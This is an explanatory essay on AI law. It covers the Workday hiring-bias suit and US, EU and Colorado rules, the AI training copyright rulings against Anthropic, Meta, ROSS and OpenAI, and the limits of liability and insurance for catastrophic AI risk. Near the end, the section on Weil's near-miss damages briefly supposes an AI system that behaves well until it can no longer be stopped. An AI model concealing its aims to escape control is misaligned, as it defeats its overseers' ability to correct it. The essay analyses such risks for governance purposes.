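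Later rulings have settled further questions one at a time. In March 2026 Judge Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. The federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held the opposite, but their decisions do not bind a court in California. In the same order she dismissed a disability claim because, as Bussing explains, the plaintiffs had not alleged that the software could detect cancer or asthma. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that the plaintiffs' revised claim described how a program could pick up signs such as medical leave, and that Judge Lin let it proceed in June. She also held that under California law Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable.

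No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the case data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both sides in March 2027.

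The plaintiffs may lose if Workday is right about the evidence, and more than three years is a long wait for either side. Still, the case shows how courts can apply the law while people dispute how to measure bias. The claimants and the opportunities they lost can be identified. A judge can order a company to hand over records, hear experts who prefer different statistics, and decide one issue without resolving the rest. Other courts can then follow the ruling, distinguish it or reject it, as they have already done with age claims by applicants. Employers make millions of hiring decisions, so there will be more cases, an advantage that regulators of rare catastrophes lack.

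### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government's position has changed sharply. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, went further and concluded that the 1978 guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII to the extent that they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone.

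National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House's regulatory reviewers a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, the version that matters most to private employers. The EEOC's agenda projected that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027. The Labor Department's version lapsed on October 26, 2026.

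The official four-fifths rule may therefore disappear, but disparate impact liability would remain, because Congress put it in Title VII and agencies cannot repeal a statute. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Employers might be worse off in one respect, because they would lose official guidance on how to show that a test is valid.

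This disagreement is about how to describe the target outcome as well as how to measure it. The administration wants the law to concentrate on intentional discrimination, while the plaintiffs in *Mobley* want it to cover unequal effects too. Courts can keep hearing the cases in the meantime because Congress's choice remains binding until Congress or the Supreme Court changes it.

Losing data could harm enforcement more than losing the four-fifths threshold, because judges can hear statistical evidence without that rule, but nobody can compare selection rates without knowing who applied. The EEOC plans a separate proposal to end the duty to keep data that permit analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. In July 2026 it also voted 2–1 to propose ending many employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their staff. More than 110,000 employers file the main report, according to National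 Law Review's *Another Rescission Mission* (2026). Future defendants might make the argument Workday made about the missing age data.

### Audits, data rules and notices

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates ratios like the one in the four-fifths rule, by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing under Title VII could use that ratio as evidence. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so it would not help Mobley with either claim.

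Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so.

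City officials did not do much better. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but a penalty has little effect if nobody finds the violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

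The city failed to tell compliance from violation because the law left employers to decide whether they were covered and gave officials no easy way to check. The failure did not come from a missing description of fairness, since the city knew exactly which ratios it wanted.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit, to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps against them. The Act doesn't specify which of the fairness measures should be equal across groups. It leaves such details largely to technical standards, and delays to those standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August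 2026 to December 2027.

Colorado's law has shifted from making companies manage the risk of discrimination to making them give notice. The state's 2024 Act would have required companies that used high-risk systems to take reasonable care, assess the systems' impact and set up governance programmes. After lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department, the state replaced the Act in May 2026, before those duties took effect. National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026) lists formal risk programmes, impact assessments and bias audits among the obligations legislators removed.

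Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. A company must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. They can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, can have a trained person reconsider the decision. That person must have authority to overrule the tool and may not simply accept its output. Companies must keep records for at least three years.

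Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one additional employee's time.

### Whether audits and notices change anything

A company can follow all of these procedures and still discriminate. An employer in New York can publish a ratio that indicates bias, and one in Colorado can explain each of a thousand biased rejections. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that Colorado's replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Human review may not help much. A reviewer who sees one rejected application at a time can notice that the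 program misread a qualification, but not that it rejects older people twice as often as younger ones.

The best reply is that neither New York nor Colorado relies on procedure alone. Colorado's new law leaves existing discrimination law in place, and complying with the notice rules is no defence to a discrimination claim. A company also cannot escape liability by blaming the tool. Developers and the companies that use their tools share liability according to fault, and a contract cannot make one side pay for the other's discrimination. According to Mills, Connecticut has also barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

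Notices can also make those claims easier to bring. Few people have sued over AI hiring tools so far, and experts suggest that many applicants don't know employers use them, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French news report on the case. A rejected applicant in Colorado will be able to learn the tool's name, version and developer, which would help answer Workday's objection that most of the people suing it cannot show that its software scored them.

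However, the reply is stronger for disparate treatment than for disparate impact. An individual explanation may expose a rule like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used. To show disparate impact, someone needs figures for whole groups, and Colorado's notice law does not require companies to calculate them. A separate Colorado law requires employers to keep reporting workforce demographics if the federal reporting requirement ends. But those reports describe the people a company employs, and a hiring case also requires data on who applied and was turned away.

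## Copyright: an old rule applied to a new use

Copyright law, like discrimination law, long predates the training of language models on novels. The owner of an original work has the exclusive right to copy, distribute, perform, display or adapt it, according to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library*. Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the ideas, facts or methods behind it. So anyone may read a novel, remember it and write a rival one without paying the author again.

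Training a model resembles both copying and reading. To train its Claude models, Anthropic made a working copy of each book it selected, stripped out headers and page numbers, converted the text into numbers and copied those numbers repeatedly. Yet what Claude writes afterwards may not resemble any of the books. If courts judge the company by the copies it made, it infringed copyright on an enormous scale, but if they judge it by what Claude writes, it may have done little more than a well-read novelist does.

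The U.S. Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in order to promote progress, but that purpose doesn't settle the question. Authors can argue that people will write fewer good books if nobody pays for them, and developers can argue that their models are progress too. Some authors want a fee and others want to be able to refuse, while developers generally want to train on anything they can lawfully read.

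### Four factors and four novels

Most of the American cases turn on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Copyright Act gives courts four factors to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the defendant used
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

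The Act sets no weights and no passing score. The party that did the copying has to show that it was fair.

In August 2024, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors sued Anthropic, which had copied four of her novels. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered each of the fair use factors in turn.

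To judge the purpose of a use, courts ask whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. People buy Bartz's thrillers to enjoy the story, but Anthropic used them to map statistical relationships between pieces of text so that a model could write text of its own. Alsup accepted that the company had picked the authors' books for their good writing, but he compared the model to a reader who learns from the classics and then writes something different. He found the use "exceedingly transformative". The authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books, which helped Anthropic. Alsup wrote that the authors would have had a different case if Claude had done so.

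The second factor weighed against Anthropic because the books were expressive works, and fiction in particular is close to the core of what copyright protects.

On the third factor, copying a whole novel normally counts against the copier, but Alsup gave more weight to the fact that none of the novels' text reached the public. The authors pointed out that Anthropic could have trained Claude without their books. He agreed, but because a model needs billions of words, he thought it was reasonable to use many books, and about as reasonable to use any one book as any other.

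The remaining factor was harm to the market. The authors predicted that training would lead to an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed they were right, but replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect and that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from competition. The authors also said they were losing fees from an emerging market in licences for AI training. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but held that the Act did not entitle them to it. With three factors in its favour, Anthropic won on training.

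### The pirated library

Anthropic lost on how it had obtained many of the books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that the scanning was fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper copy that the company had paid for and then destroyed. He held that the pirated library was not fair use, because Anthropic had kept those files even after deciding never to train on some of them, and each one took the place of a copy it could have bought. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages.

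American law makes such damages fairly easy to award, because an owner who registered a work in time can choose statutory damages without proving any loss. These usually run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 482,000 works eventually involved, the total could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before legal fees. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), authors and publishers had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works by April, and the owners of 1,802 works had opted out. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files.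 The settlement does not release claims about Claude's outputs, Anthropic's future conduct or books missing from the agreed list, and it sets no binding precedent.

The two sides still disagree about what was fair. Bartz calls the deal a first step toward accountability for "breathtaking theft" (Los Angeles Times, *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026). Anthropic's deputy general counsel told the Associated Press that the case was a landmark because it showed that training on books is fair use (*Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026).

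### Three courts on harm to the market

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for a developer but took a very different view of the market. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that they had no evidence of it. He warned, however, that training without permission would be unlawful "in many circumstances". His main concern was market dilution, in which a model produces so many competing works that human authors sell fewer of theirs, even if none of the new works copies theirs. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time.

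Dilution is difficult for any one author to prove. If Anthropic had not trained Claude on Bartz's novels, Claude would probably write thrillers about as well, and she would face the same competition. Under fair use law, courts can partly avoid this difficulty by considering what would happen if the conduct became "unrestricted and widespread". Music trade groups stress this test in a brief described in *Pryor Cashman Continues To Support Creative Community In AI Copyright Case* (Weigensberg, 2026). A court would then compare a world where every developer trains on every novel for free with one where none does, but somebody would still have to estimate the difference in sales.

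Music publishers are now trying to supply such evidence in a suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing on October 21, 2026, covered in The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence in AI copyright*, their lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months. Anthropic's lawyer replied that demand for the publishers' lyrics had not fallen. The number of requests does not show how many sales the publishers lost, since a person who asks Claude for a birthday song might never have paid for one. Judge Eumi Lee questioned the claimed threat to the market but did not rule. At another hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Atkins 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

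A court that counts lost licence fees as harm assumes part of what it has to decide. The owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, and the developer needs one only if training isn't fair use. Chhabria rejected the claim that lost fees count as harm for this reason, and he and Alsup agreed on this point.

The first federal appeals court to consider AI training did count lost fees. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. After Thomson Reuters refused a licence, ROSS trained its system on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had prepared using thousands of headnotes. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held that this was not fair use. Legal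 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the judges found harm to Westlaw's own market and a potential market for training data. They also counted against ROSS the fact that it could have trained on the judgments themselves, which are free.

| Alleged harm | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition from what the AI produces | Does not count | Can count, but the authors had no evidence | Counts, because ROSS built its product to replace Westlaw |
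| Lost fees for training licences | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

The contradiction is smaller than it looks in the table. ROSS's system found existing passages and wrote nothing new, and the Third Circuit expressly excluded generative AI from its ruling. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", as National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* notes. The case now returns to Delaware for a decision on damages.

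In California, Chhabria decided in July 2026 that the authors suing Meta should wait to appeal until a higher court can consider the question together with other cases, according to Weld's *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (2026). Meanwhile, they are pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded books while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. In October, Chhabria also took over three later suits by authors against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

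### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and other publishers have joined the suit. Unlike Bartz, the newspaper says the defendants' chatbot sometimes repeated its work word for word. It also objects that the companies used its journalism to build products that replace it, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case over training*.

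The federal government sided with OpenAI in September 2026. Its brief is only advisory, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*, but it appears to be the government's first intervention in any of these cases. The Justice Department wants the court to judge training separately from outputs, so that an infringing answer from ChatGPT would not make the training unlawful. The U.S. Copyright Office had been more cautious, concluding in a May 2025 report that fair use would depend on facts such as the source of the works, the model's purpose and the available licences, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

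In November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in their case, which they say involves 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). On December 4, a federal appeals court in New York revived a separate suit by two media companies, which object that OpenAI removed the copyright information from their articles before training on them (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

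### An exception with an opt-out

European legislators settled more of this in advance. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) unless the owner has opted out. Owners of online works must opt out in a machine-readable form, such as an instruction to the programs that collect web pages. Universities and similar bodies doing scientific research may ignore the opt-out.

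Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, the summary must list the main collections of data and the most heavily used websites, but not every book.

In Kaplow's terms, fair use is an open-ended standard, while the European exception is closer to a rule. A developer can check for an opt-out before copying a page, whereas in the United States it has to guess how a judge will weigh four factors. But the exception makes authors responsible for opting out. A novelist who has never heard of the opt-out has in effect given permission, and one who opts out today cannot remove a book from a model trained two years ago.

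The directive also left open whether its mining exception covers copies stored inside a model. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT could produce large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, such as for a song's chorus. The court decided that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them as probability values still counts as copying. It held that the mining exception covers temporary analysis but not a lasting copy inside a model, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that OpenAI has appealed, arguing that models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can call up.

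A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of model. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on millions of pictures, including Getty's. Getty dropped its claim about training after witnesses testified that all the training took place outside Britain, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The court disagreed because the model had never contained or stored a copy of a picture, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks in some images. Its appeal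 on the "infringing copy" point reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports.

The two rulings may differ partly because GEMA had evidence of a model reproducing lyrics, but the courts also disagree on the law. In 2026 the Munich court also ruled against Suno, an American music generator, and likened memorisation in a model to the compression of a song in an MP3 file. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges spent 30 pages on American fair use and concluded that Suno's training in the United States had broken American law too. Suno has said it may appeal.

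A court in Delhi has also ruled that foreign servers alone do not put a claim outside its jurisdiction. In July 2026 it agreed to hear an Indian news agency's claim against OpenAI but declined to restrain the company before a full trial, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026).

### Acting without agreement

Nobody in these cases had an agreed description of a fair bargain between authors and developers, but the courts could still act, largely because copyright gave them identifiable owners and a way to put a price on the harm. Bartz could name the novels that Anthropic had copied, and the lawyers could list 482,000 works and find an owner to pay for most of them. Statutory damages let a judge award money without deciding what a novel is worth as training data. Courts could also approve narrower remedies, such as deleting pirated files or keeping a chatbot from reproducing lyrics,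 without deciding whether training was fair.

Courts also had time to correct mistakes. In the ROSS case, Judge Stephanos Bibas decided in 2023 that a jury should consider important questions about originality and fair use. Lerner David's *AI Training Held To Constitute Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes how he largely reversed himself in February 2025. An appeals court then reviewed the new decision. Chhabria's ruling showed later claimants what evidence they would need.

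The delay was tolerable because money could compensate for most of the harm. Judge Lee gave this reason in March 2025 when she refused to stop Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while their case continued. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reports that other developers were already paying for licences, so a court could work out later what Anthropic owed.

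### Rulings after the training is done

Authors have reason to complain that this help comes late. Anthropic downloaded its first pirated collection in early 2021, and a court approved payment more than five years later. By then the company had trained and sold several generations of models. The TechTarget article *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use* reports that Judge Lee also worried that an order to retrain released models could impose "unforeseeable costs" on Anthropic. Such an order becomes more expensive each year that a developer keeps building on the disputed data, so a judge becomes less likely to grant it. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and the Third Circuit upheld its victory six years later, when ROSS was no longer operating.

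Defenders of the courts can reply that lawsuits, and even the fear of them, change how companies behave. Anthropic's staff became "not so gung ho" about pirated books "for legal reasons", and in February 2024, six months before Bartz sued, the company hired a former Google executive to find another source of books. In January 2025, while the publishers' suit was under way, Anthropic agreed to maintain safeguards against reproducing their lyrics. OpenAI has bought licences from News Corp, the *Financial Times* and Shutterstock. Judge Lee noted that the market for training licences had grown during the publishers' lawsuit, according to their own evidence.

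The reply is persuasive about piracy but weaker about payment. Anthropic's new executive emailed major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. The company instead bought printed books, a method Alsup approved in his ruling. Many of the books were second-hand, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales.

How willing later developers are to buy licences will depend on the pending cases. A developer may need only one lawful copy of each book if courts adopt the Justice Department's view, but may need a licence for each book if they extend the Third Circuit's reasoning to generative AI. Until the courts decide, a developer that buys a licence is partly insuring itself against losing a lawsuit.

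## Why catastrophic risk defeats the usual legal methods

A developer that copies a novel without permission can pay for it later. Anthropic paid about five years late, but the authors could still collect the money and a court could still approve the payment. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no victims left to compensate and no court to approve the compensation.

Six conditions help courts to deal with bias and copyright while people disagree about the right outcome. A catastrophe can remove all of them.

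| Condition | Bias | Copyright | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | The rejected applicant | The owner of the work | Perhaps millions of people, and nobody in particular beforehand |
| Measurable loss | Lost pay or credit | Lost fees, or statutory damages | Potentially more than money can repair |
| Defendant able to pay | Usually | Usually | Only up to the value of the firm and its insurance |
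| Traceable cause | Disputed, but companies keep records | The copy itself | Unclear if anyone can download the model |
| Repeated cases | Millions of decisions | Many similar lawsuits | Few or none, apart from near misses |
| Correctable error | A new decision or back pay | Payment or deletion | Possibly none |

The last column describes a catastrophe far above the $1 billion threshold in recent American laws. If a model helped someone do $1 billion of damage to hospitals, there would be many claimants, and a large developer could compensate them, as Anthropic agreed to pay more than that to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

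Lawsuits over a shooting in Canada suggest how far ordinary law can go. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits against OpenAI, which had closed the killer's first account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI replies that the case fell short of its threshold for a report, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. A judge may reject the claims but can decide them, because the victims are identifiable, the company has money to pay damages,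 and more than 29,000 messages are available as evidence.

The conditions fail gradually as the harm grows or becomes harder to trace. A developer can log what people ask a model that runs on its servers, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy in private. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to show which model the attacker used. Because victims must prove causation, a developer has some reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier kind of release.

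A court that misjudges one hiring case can apply the lesson to later ones, and a judge who misjudges fair use can reverse the decision. After a catastrophe such as a pandemic, however, no ruling can undo the harm, and there may be no later case in which to apply the lesson.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and direct safety regulation: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic risks from AI, the limits on what firms could pay and the chance that they escape a lawsuit favour regulation. The first consideration favours liability, because developers understand their models much better than officials do and can use that knowledge to prevent accidents without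 having to explain it to an inspector. But liability gives them a reason to do so only if they expect to pay for the accidents.

### The defendant who cannot pay

Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders them to pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of somebody with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Owing $100,000 is no worse for that person than owing $30,000. A company is in the same position if it might cause more harm than its assets could cover.

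Suppose a firm worth $50 billion wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. Liability therefore gives it only 5% of the incentive it needs. For any firm with assets A that might cause a larger harm L, this fraction is A ÷ L, regardless of how likely the harm is, because the probability cancels out.

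Now suppose a precaution would cost $400 million and halve the risk, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. By Learned Hand's formula, the firm should take it. But under strict liability, where being careful is no defence, the precaution would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $250 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not take it.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts regard this precaution as reasonable care, taking it saves the firm the whole $500 million of expected liability, which is more than the precaution costs. But if the precaution cost $1 billion, the firm would have no financial reason to take it under either rule, even though the benefit to society would still exceed the cost.

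Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence, and compares two ways of releasing a model. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other, more profitable one has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, a developer worth less than $1 trillion has no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Negligence gives it some reason, because a jury might find the safer release reasonable. This advantage depends on juries recognising reasonable care, and Ramakrishnan considers the problem severe even under negligence.

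The $50 billion figure is low for the richest developers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's share-sale filing, the blogger Zvi puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, which would raise the fraction of a $1 trillion disaster it could pay for from 5% to 13%. Shareholders would also lose the value of their shares, which can be many times a company's cash. For a developer with a market value above $1 trillion, the fear of losing everything could be enough to deter a $1 trillion disaster. But that fear would be no stronger for a disaster five times as large, and victims could not collect market value that the company had already lost.

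Liability could even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has already caused a ruinous harm but has not yet lost in court. Such a company may gamble on a risky new model, because it has little left to lose and success could save it.

### Evidence that a developer may not want

A company that tests its product for dangers may create documents that a plaintiff's lawyer later uses against it. Testing can help prove that the company was careful, but it can also prove that the company knew about a risk, which may lead to punitive damages (money awarded to punish, on top of compensation). Makers of toxic substances have long been tempted to remain ignorant for this reason. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI, because society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, and no regulator yet requires testing as American agencies can for chemicals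 or cars.

Switching between strict liability and negligence would not remove the temptation. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harms, disclose them, or hire independent evaluators, but doubts that this would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and wanted legal duties to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed.

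In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil disagreed with an earlier article, co-written by Ramakrishnan, that gave liability a supporting role. Weil mainly argues that liability deals directly with the basic problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. That is a good reason to want liability, but the $50 billion firm would still pay for only a twentieth of the risk. Weil accepts this and has proposed ways to make up the difference.

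Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 does not focus on liability for harm, unlike SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 53 also caps financial penalties at $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size may persuade a developer to file the reports the law requires, but it adds almost nothing to the incentives in the trillion-dollar example.

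### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Weil wants courts to make developers pay for some of that expected harm earlier, through punitive damages when they cause a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

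In the example of the $50 billion firm, ordinary liability leaves $9.5 billion of the expected harm uncovered. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 20% chance of causing a near miss. Punitive damages of $47.5 billion for a near miss would cover the gap, since 20% of $47.5 billion is $9.5 billion, and the firm could just about pay them. But if the chance of a near miss were only 10%, the damages would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the firm is worth. With these figures, the proposal works fully only if a near miss is at least 19 times as likely as the disaster.

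Weil concedes that liability will probably not deter disasters that are unlikely to come with near misses, such as an AI system behaving well until it can no longer be stopped. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also acknowledges that developers might remove the warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. He would therefore tie damages for a smaller harm to how closely preventing it is connected with preventing the larger one.

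That connection would be hard to prove in court. A judge would also need estimates of how likely the disaster was and how bad it would have been, and nobody has those numbers. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $47.5 billion would be 4,750 times the compensation. Weil's proposal depends on courts treating near misses differently, which they might do.

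### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make the insurer's money, as well as the developer's, available to pay for harm. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that government require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Insurers would inspect the developers, attach conditions to their policies, and charge more for models that are hard to evaluate. Officials would set the minimum and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge which models were safe. Weil prefers insurers to verifiers whom the developers choose and pay, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

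Developers have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would cover losses the victims would otherwise bear. For the $50 billion firm facing a $1 trillion loss, that share would be 95%. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, or 0.03% of $1 trillion.

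If the law required the $50 billion firm to carry $100 billion of insurance, the firm and its insurer would together face 15% of the expected harm instead of 5%. But the firm might not become more careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken them when insurers cannot. An insurer can check whether a developer has secured its model weights, but will find it harder to tell whether the safety team has enough time and authority to do its work.

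The insurer also has to set a price without a record of AI catastrophes. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of losses, and insured nuclear reactors from 1957 although none had melted down. They can charge extra for what they don't know and adjust the price every year based on test results, the computation that went into a model and how widely people use it.

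Besides a record of accidents, a liability insurer needs a way to predict what courts will decide, because it pays what its customer legally owes. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability standards, which only government can provide. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, likewise say that insurance probably won't work without liability. Even if insurance is compulsory, then, someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

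Insurers have so far been reducing their coverage of AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. This makes sense if the premium is an estimate of the risk. But if every insurer refused to cover frontier developers, a legal requirement to insure would ban frontier development without anyone having decided that the risk justified a ban.

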